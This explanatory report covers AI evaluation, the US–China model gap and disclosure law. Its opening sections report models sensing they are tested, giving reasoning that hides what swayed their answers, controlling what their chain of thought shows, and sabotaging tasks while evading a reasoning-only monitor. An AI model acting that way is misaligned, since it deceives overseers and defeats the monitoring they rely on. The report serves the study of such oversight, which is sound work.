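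Realistic tasks also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' programming work, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

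### What visible reasoning lets outsiders check

Much of the evidence on evaluation awareness comes from the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write. Testers can search this text for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, planned to break a rule or relied on a hint. They can then check whether its final answer honestly describes what it did.

Anyone who runs Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 on their own hardware can read the model's full reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic usually show customers only a summary. If the summary contains no sign that the model suspected it was being tested, an outsider can't tell whether the model had no suspicion or the summary left it out. Public tests of evaluation awareness may therefore be more complete for open-weight models.

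Developers hide the full text of a model's reasoning partly for commercial reasons, since it is valuable for distillation. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it cited competition and the user's experience. It also gave a safety reason, which was that showing customers everything would require training the model to keep its reasoning polite and acceptable, and the model might then learn to leave out the thoughts most important for monitoring. Anthropic gives a related assurance in its Claude Opus 4.5 card that it continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Neither the commercial reason nor the safety reason justifies withholding the text from a trusted evaluator.

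Full access has limits as well, because the written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. OpenAI tests this by adding something to a task, such as a hint, and checking whether a second model can detect from the chain of thought that the addition influenced the result. On some health questions where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

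Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI told three models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks that required it, so the danger is greatest for harmful acts that take little thought.

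Records of a model's actions can help reveal sabotage that its reasoning does not show. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra often escaped detection by a monitor that had access only to its reasoning, but almost never by a specialised monitor that also had access to its actions. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which must limit false alarms, performed worse than the specialised monitor. A developer that relies on monitoring as a safeguard should therefore report what information the monitor had access to, how many violations it missed and how often it raised a false alarm.

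Outsiders can read everything that open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek write, but they lack information about how the developers trained them. A clean chain of thought is good evidence only if the developer didn't train the model to produce one. Each developer could state in one sentence of the model card whether graders ever rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning.

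## Checking capability claims by independent testing

When DeepSeek launched V4 Pro in April 2026, its own tests showed the model performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro the same month and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The weights are public, so CAISI could run the model without DeepSeek's help, and other testers can do the same to check CAISI's results.

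### How CAISI tested V4 Pro

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, so a tester who chose among them after seeing the results could have put either model ahead. Testers could make such a commitment easy to verify by publishing a dated list of benchmarks before the model comes out.

CAISI then ran the downloaded weights on rented Nvidia chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommends for temperature, top-p, context length, reply length, system prompt and reasoning. A developer can't easily blame a low score on settings it recommended. These settings can also change scores noticeably. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

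CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its own setup. The match makes it unlikely that a faulty installation generally lowered V4 Pro's scores. But GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions, so it could not reveal a problem with how the harness handled V4 Pro's tool calls. Two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind Opus 4.6 were agentic, and reproducing one of DeepSeek's agentic scores would have been a better check on those two results.

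For the agentic tests, CAISI gave every model the same harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. It also fixed a budget in "weighted tokens":

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones, and resending its earlier work at each step brings the total input to 10 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 limit CAISI set for SWE-bench Verified. The limit for the other two agentic tests was one million. The weights are similar to the relative prices of output, new input and cached input, so the budget works roughly like a spending limit that does not depend on individual developers' prices.

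As a last precaution, CAISI included two held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are private. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, though a small number of third parties may have seen those puzzles.

### Results on public and held-out benchmarks

The percentages below are the models' scores at high reasoning effort. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, from only part of the test.

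| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
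| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held-out | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

On the six public benchmarks other than the hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored an average of 0.7 points higher than Opus 4.6, which fits DeepSeek's account. It scored 14 to 17 points lower on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's technical report. The choice of benchmarks therefore explains most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates.

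V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 4.6 scored 19 points lower and GPT-5.5 only 3. V4 Pro may have seen the public questions in training, but PortBench may also be much harder for weaker models, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a gap of 32 points. V4 Pro did badly on the hacking puzzles even though they are public, so having seen public questions is probably not the full explanation. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro for the kinds of test it planned to report, or chosen to report the tests on which the model did well.

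Held-out tasks can also leak to a developer when its closed model is tested through the developer's own service. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro itself, so any unfair advantage from earlier exposure to these tasks more likely went to a US developer than to DeepSeek.

The size of the gap on a single benchmark is also uncertain. V4 Pro's PortBench score has a standard error of 5.4 points. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 is about the same, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap runs from about 1 to 31 points.

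### How CAISI turned the scores into months

CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The chance of success, p, is 50% when a model's ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

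GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times as high. What this means in percentages depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

An easy benchmark therefore hides most of the difference between two models, as the mathematics tests do here.

A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks also hides some of the difference. Suppose V4 Pro solves 95% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half, for a total of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99.6% and 43%, for a total of 71%. Calculated from the totals, its odds would be only 2.5 times V4 Pro's. The gaps in CAISI's results are therefore compatible with a 14-fold difference in odds, even though most of them look much smaller.

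V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini corresponds to odds 1.3 times as high. Their confidence intervals, 772–828 and 703–795, overlap, which doesn't by itself mean the models are equally good. If the errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points. V4 Pro is probably slightly better, though the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard.

This method assumes that a more capable model has better odds on every task. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points above V4 Pro, so it should have about three times V4 Pro's odds of success in science and mathematics as well as in hacking. Yet V4 Pro did slightly better on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks. These tests are small and most scores are near the maximum, so the differences could be due to chance. V4 Pro may also be strong in some subjects and weak in others, which a single number cannot show. *Item Response Theory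 for AI Safety* explains how to look for this in the results for individual tasks. A model that fails easy tasks and passes much harder ones is behaving unexpectedly, even if its total score is ordinary.

CAISI estimated the lag in months by finding when the best US models had reached V4 Pro's level. The match was GPT-5, from August 2025. US models then took about six months to reach Opus 4.6's score, which is 200 points higher, so an error of 28 points would change the lag by less than a month. A different set of benchmarks could change it much more.

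### Would other choices change the result?

CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and divided each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine, so it counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. A simple average of the percentages shows how much the weighting matters:

| Weighting | V4 Pro compared with Opus 4.6 |
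|---|---|
| Five areas equally, as CAISI did | 7.7 points behind |
| Four areas equally, without abstract reasoning | 5.3 points behind |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 4.8 points behind |
| Seven public benchmarks equally | 1.4 points behind |

V4 Pro is behind every time, so the finding that it trails is fairly robust. A buyer should still check the results for their own kind of work. Someone who needs answers to science questions, for example, has little reason to prefer Opus 4.6 on this evidence.

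The harness may also have affected the result. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. A shared harness that suited V4 Pro badly could explain part of the PortBench gap. It would not explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of puzzles rather than work with tools. Running V4 Pro in a second harness would help show whether the harness lowered its PortBench score.

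CAISI is part of the US government, which is another reason for caution. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda, and the Commerce Secretary had already used CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek to warn against foreign AI. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps the tasks secret, so outsiders can't check whether they favour American models.

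There is some evidence against a serious bias. ARC-AGI-2 comes from a private foundation, and V4 Pro's deficit there was even larger than on PortBench. A researcher outside the US government found a similar gap. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment estimated that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be teaching to the test, possibly without realising it.

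The Decoder also contrasts CAISI's chart, where the US lead grows over time, with Artificial Analysis' index, where it stays roughly constant. The two organisations use different benchmarks, but the difference may also come from how they express the lead. If models in both countries improve by 20 points a month and China is eight months behind, the gap is 160 points. If both countries speed up to 30 points a month, the gap will grow to 240 points while the lag remains eight months. CAISI itself says the US tends to lead by about eight months, which describes a steady lag.

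### Why estimates of the US–China gap differ

The size of the gap has become important in policy debates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. On that view, an eight-month lead allows twice the delay of a four-month one. Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

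Published estimates of the lead cover different models and skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AISI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, both cover hacking. Two other estimates, Epoch AI and Epoch AI (2026), use Epoch AI's general index of many benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

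| Source | Models compared | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with US models | Five areas | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | Several areas | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with US models since 2023 | General index | 7 on average (4–14) |
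| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight with closed models, to 1 September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |

CAISI's general estimate of China's lag fell by two months between May and July, even though GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of V4 Pro on all seven non-hacking benchmarks that the two evaluations shared. GLM-5.2 also came out two months later, so an equally capable model should have had a longer lag. Part of the fall came from hacking, where GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the puzzles. Another part may come from a change in method, because CAISI's July results did not include ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark on which V4 Pro had been furthest behind Opus 4.6.

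The hacking estimates agree more closely than the table's range suggests. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using different tasks and a smaller budget. AISI's upper figure of seven months comes from long attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers that comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

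GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2 but has a longer estimated lag. The two estimates used different methods, but uneven progress is probably part of the reason. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. A model that falls just short of such a jump will have a longer lag than a model of similar ability released a few months earlier. AISI warned that its finding could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

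News reports often apply these hacking results to AI in general. NDTV reported AISI's figure of four to seven months as the gap in overall performance, although AISI had written that its results support no conclusions about other abilities. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* similarly describes Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence".

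Epoch AI's two averages, seven months and four, are easier to reconcile. The seven-month average starts in 2023 and compares countries, while the four-month average covers only 2026 and compares open-weight with closed models. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the different dates probably matter more than the different groups. Epoch AI also gives the four-month lag as 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to different numbers of months, depending on whose progress is used to convert it.

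Some estimates reuse the same data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general gap of four to eight months, but took it from external sources, so it is not a separate measurement.

### The "3 percent" gap and other rankings

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had fallen to around 3%, "the lowest on record". The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence and is based on LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) identifies the Anthropic model as Fable 5.1. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of Fable 5.1's score.

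Converting this percentage into months requires knowing how quickly LiveBench scores have been rising. The percentage also tends to shrink as a test becomes easier for both models. For example, a model with half its rival's odds of success might score 50% against 67% on a hard test, a relative gap of 25%, but 90% against 95% on an easy test, a gap of 5%. This effect may explain some of the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap, from 15% early in the year to 9% in May.

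China Daily's article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. That is below the supposed record low in October and far below Bloomberg Intelligence's 9% in May, so the two series clearly measure different things. The LiveBench comparison also covers only the best model from each country, and just three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Scores from Artificial Analysis appear to show the reverse trend. In the months after Kimi K3's launch, K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the firm's index, three points below Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it is very unlikely to have become 13 points worse. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests between the two sets of scores. The 18-point gap reflects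 both the new tests and newer, stronger US models. Comparing old models, such as K3 and Opus 5, on the new index would be the easiest way to separate the two effects.

Axios ran the boldest headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the day after K3's launch. K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the testing firm Arena's comparison of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. This was a real success on one kind of work. Within weeks, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 far behind the leading US models at hacking.

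### What open and closed models allow testers to do

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers. Another laboratory can repeat the test with the same files. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or another company's service might produce different results, especially for security and safeguards.

The main obstacle to independent testing is hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised processors. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top one, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. A university may therefore be unable to afford to check a claim about K3, even though it is allowed to.

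Testing closed models takes less equipment than testing open-weight ones, but more cooperation from the developer. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. An outsider with enough hardware can therefore rerun the tests of GLM-5.2 but not those of the three American models. Testers who use the public versions still depend on a service that the developer can change or shut down.

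Two US developers have recently given outside evaluators deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members now have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

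OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. When flagship models change every few weeks, a finding published two months late may concern a model that customers have already replaced.

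Testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model after its release without an agreement of this kind. They would need one to run unrestricted tests before release, or to inspect the developer's training records and unpublished results. They depend on the developer as much for Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max as for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What evaluators should disclose about themselves

The Canadian government has published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the international AAIMES Network, which also wrote the testing guide. It applies to developers, government agencies and independent researchers. Under the guidance, they should state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

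On the last point, the guidance tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the model's developer or deployer, and their position and interests more generally. It does not list specific items. The cases above suggest some:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Employer and funders | CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department; Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called its report partly advocacy |
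| Source and terms of access | METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to the models it assesses |
| Anyone who can redact or delay the findings | Readers need to know whether a missing result was withheld |
| Authors of private tests, and everyone who has seen them | CAISI wrote PortBench; OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems |

An organization with an interest in a result can still get it right. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months is close to Epoch AI's average of four, although Mozilla used different data. But a reader who knows about the interest can look for a second source and give more weight to findings that go against it, such as CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a comparable US model.

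The AAIMES Network also recommends that evaluators who withhold test questions explain how they created and checked them, perhaps with invented examples. For PortBench, CAISI could go further and let an institute in another country rerun the test. This would expose the tasks to one more organisation, but readers would no longer have to rely on CAISI alone.

If CAISI also published its task-level results, other researchers could recalculate the combined score with their own weights. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how researchers could also use such data to check whether each task separates strong models from weak ones, and to look for signs that a benchmark partly measures something irrelevant, such as contamination or familiarity with its format.

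## What the law requires in the EU, the United States and China

Moonshot voluntarily published the footnotes to its Kimi K3 table, and OpenAI voluntarily published the corrections to its Astra system card. Legal disclosure duties are narrower and mostly concern training data and severe risks. A developer's duties depend on where it offers the model, how much computing power it used for training and, in the EU, the terms of the model's licence.

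### Which models the laws cover

The EU puts its strictest duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. California and New York use 10^26, ten times as many. For pretraining, a common estimate of the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. The model uses about two to predict the token, and the training procedure uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro below assumes 36 trillion tokens, the figure People's Daily Online gave for a Qwen-based model.

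| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

K3.1 Pro would pass the EU threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens and the American threshold after about 160 trillion. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, on which Moonshot spent heavily, so the true compute total is higher.

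The estimate for K3.1 Pro is consistent with ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Citing Epoch AI, it puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and it found no released Chinese model above 10^26 as of 20 October. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* puts the computation OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra at 10^26. The EU's strictest rules therefore probably apply to the leading Chinese and American models, while the American state laws apply in practice only to American ones.

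Computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer that uses better algorithms, or distils a stronger model, can get more ability from the same amount of computation. The EU partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are high enough. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model exceeds the threshold, since many developers don't publish their token counts.

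### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Uploading weights to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as putting a model on the market. A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU.

| Document | Which models | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | All | The public |
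| Copyright policy | All | The regulator, if it asks |
| Technical documentation, including how the developer tested the model and the results | All, apart from some open-source models | The regulator, if it asks |
| Information on abilities and limits | All, apart from some open-source models | Companies that build products on the model |
| Safety evaluations, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Models with "systemic risk", including those over 10^25 operations | The regulator |

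These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's news service. DeepSeek's original R1, from January 2025, has the later deadline, but the duties already apply to every leading model of December 2026. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties.

#### The Code of Practice

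The Act describes the duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's version, release date, architecture, size, distribution method and licence. It also covers the design of the training process, the origin of the data, and the computation and energy used. Each field shows whether the answer is for the regulator or for companies building on the model. The code encourages developers to publish their answers but does not require it. Even the regulator's version has no fields for the reasoning effort,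 harness or token budget used to obtain a benchmark score.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a general safety framework and, before releasing a model, sends the regulator a report on that model. The report must explain how the developer evaluated the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Such a report would meet much of the STREAM checklist, which asks for a sample question and details of elicitation. But STREAM is meant for public reports, and under the code signatories publish only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

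After a serious incident, signatories have between two and 15 days to send a first report to the regulator. The two-day deadline is for severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

#### Who has signed

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and identifies Meta as the best-known developer to refuse. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies can sign at any time, so a buyer should check the current list.

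*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission AI Office, 2026) states that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act and show by some other means that it does. In its guidelines, the Commission warns such developers to expect more requests for information. This matters more to the AI Office with Chinese developers than with Meta, because it can less easily learn about the Chinese developers' practices from documents they file elsewhere.

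#### The open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover the training summary or the copyright policy, and it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

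The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A licence fails the test if, for example, it forbids commercial use, restricts companies with many users, or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Applied to the leading Chinese models, the test gives mixed results:

| Model | Terms | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | MIT licence | Yes |
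| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Separate agreement for companies that sell access and take in over $20 million a year | Probably not |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for hosts with revenue above $10 billion | Doubtful |
| Qwen4-Max | No downloadable weights | No |

The licence probably makes no difference for K3.1 Pro, because training the model very likely took more than 10^25 operations, which would rule out the exemption. Moonshot would then have to give the AI Office the same documents that OpenAI must provide for Astra. Whether V4.1-Flash is exempt depends on how much computation went into it, but DeepSeek must publish the training summary either way.

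A developer can try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its licence, as Tencent did with some of its Hunyuan models. Under the guidelines, a company that still builds such a model into a product for the EU market takes on the duties itself. It would find it hard to write a training summary for a model it did not train. European buyers should therefore check a licence for geographical limits as well as fees.

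#### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, require changes, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% is more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. For a startup with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million.

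The office says it prefers to check developers' compliance through "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with them since 2025, rather than start with fines. These talks may well improve safety practices, but they produce no public record, so a customer cannot tell whether the office found a problem.

The office also has limited staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for employees of AI developers to report problems, and another for companies that build on a general-purpose model. A European company that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro and can't get the required technical information could complain through the second channel.

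The office's strongest power is to order a model's withdrawal, but this does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The safety report before release therefore matters more for these models.

### California and New York

The United States has no general federal law on disclosure by AI developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law to require safety disclosures from developers of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53, but amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill made the two laws similar.

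| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Most duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Similar |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
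| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Examples include help with biological weapons and a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

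A developer that releases a new model over the threshold, or a substantially changed version of one, has to publish a transparency report. Developers of any size have to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also have to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The AI Research Center similarly proposes that developers say what they are withholding.

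A developer could comply without publishing any benchmark scores. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban does not cover claims that a model is better than its rivals at programming. General rules on honest advertising in the US, the EU and China cover such claims, but none prescribes how to report a benchmark.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

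SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a dispute over this duty began within six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

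OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to pursue goals independently over a long period), and said it had evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute is about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote. Precise thresholds make a framework easier for outsiders to enforce and easier for the developer to break. SB 53 could therefore make developers more careful about following their frameworks but less willing to write specific ones. A legal minimum for what a framework must specify, such as a test and a result that triggers each safeguard, would reduce this problem.

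#### Foreign developers and federal bills

Neither state exempts foreign companies or open-weight models. Alibaba's revenue is well above the limit, so it would have the same duties as Google if it offered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As long as Chinese models stay below that level, California does not require a framework or safety report from their developers. It does not require them from an American company that hosts K3.1 Pro either, because the law covers those who train models. California's training data law, AB 2013, has no computing threshold and covers Chinese models that the developer offers to Californians.

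Members of Congress have made three major proposals, but none was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
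- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The second and third proposals would give officials much more information than SB 53 does. Whether customers would learn more would depend on what the new regulator published.

### Registration and standards in China

Chinese law regulates services more than models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to register generative AI services that are offered to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly all general chatbots. To register, a company submits a security assessment and supporting documents to its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC publishes lists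 of registered services, but not the assessments.

During an inspection, the company also has to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how it labelled the data. A regulator in Beijing may therefore know far more than the public about how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained a model. The rules also apply to foreign services that reach the Chinese public, which the CAC can have blocked. They do not apply to models offered only abroad or to research that never becomes a public service.

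Companies prepare the assessment using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that ignores it will have trouble registering. The standard covers training data, the model's answers and protections for users. It builds on a 2024 technical document, under which a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test set and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse.

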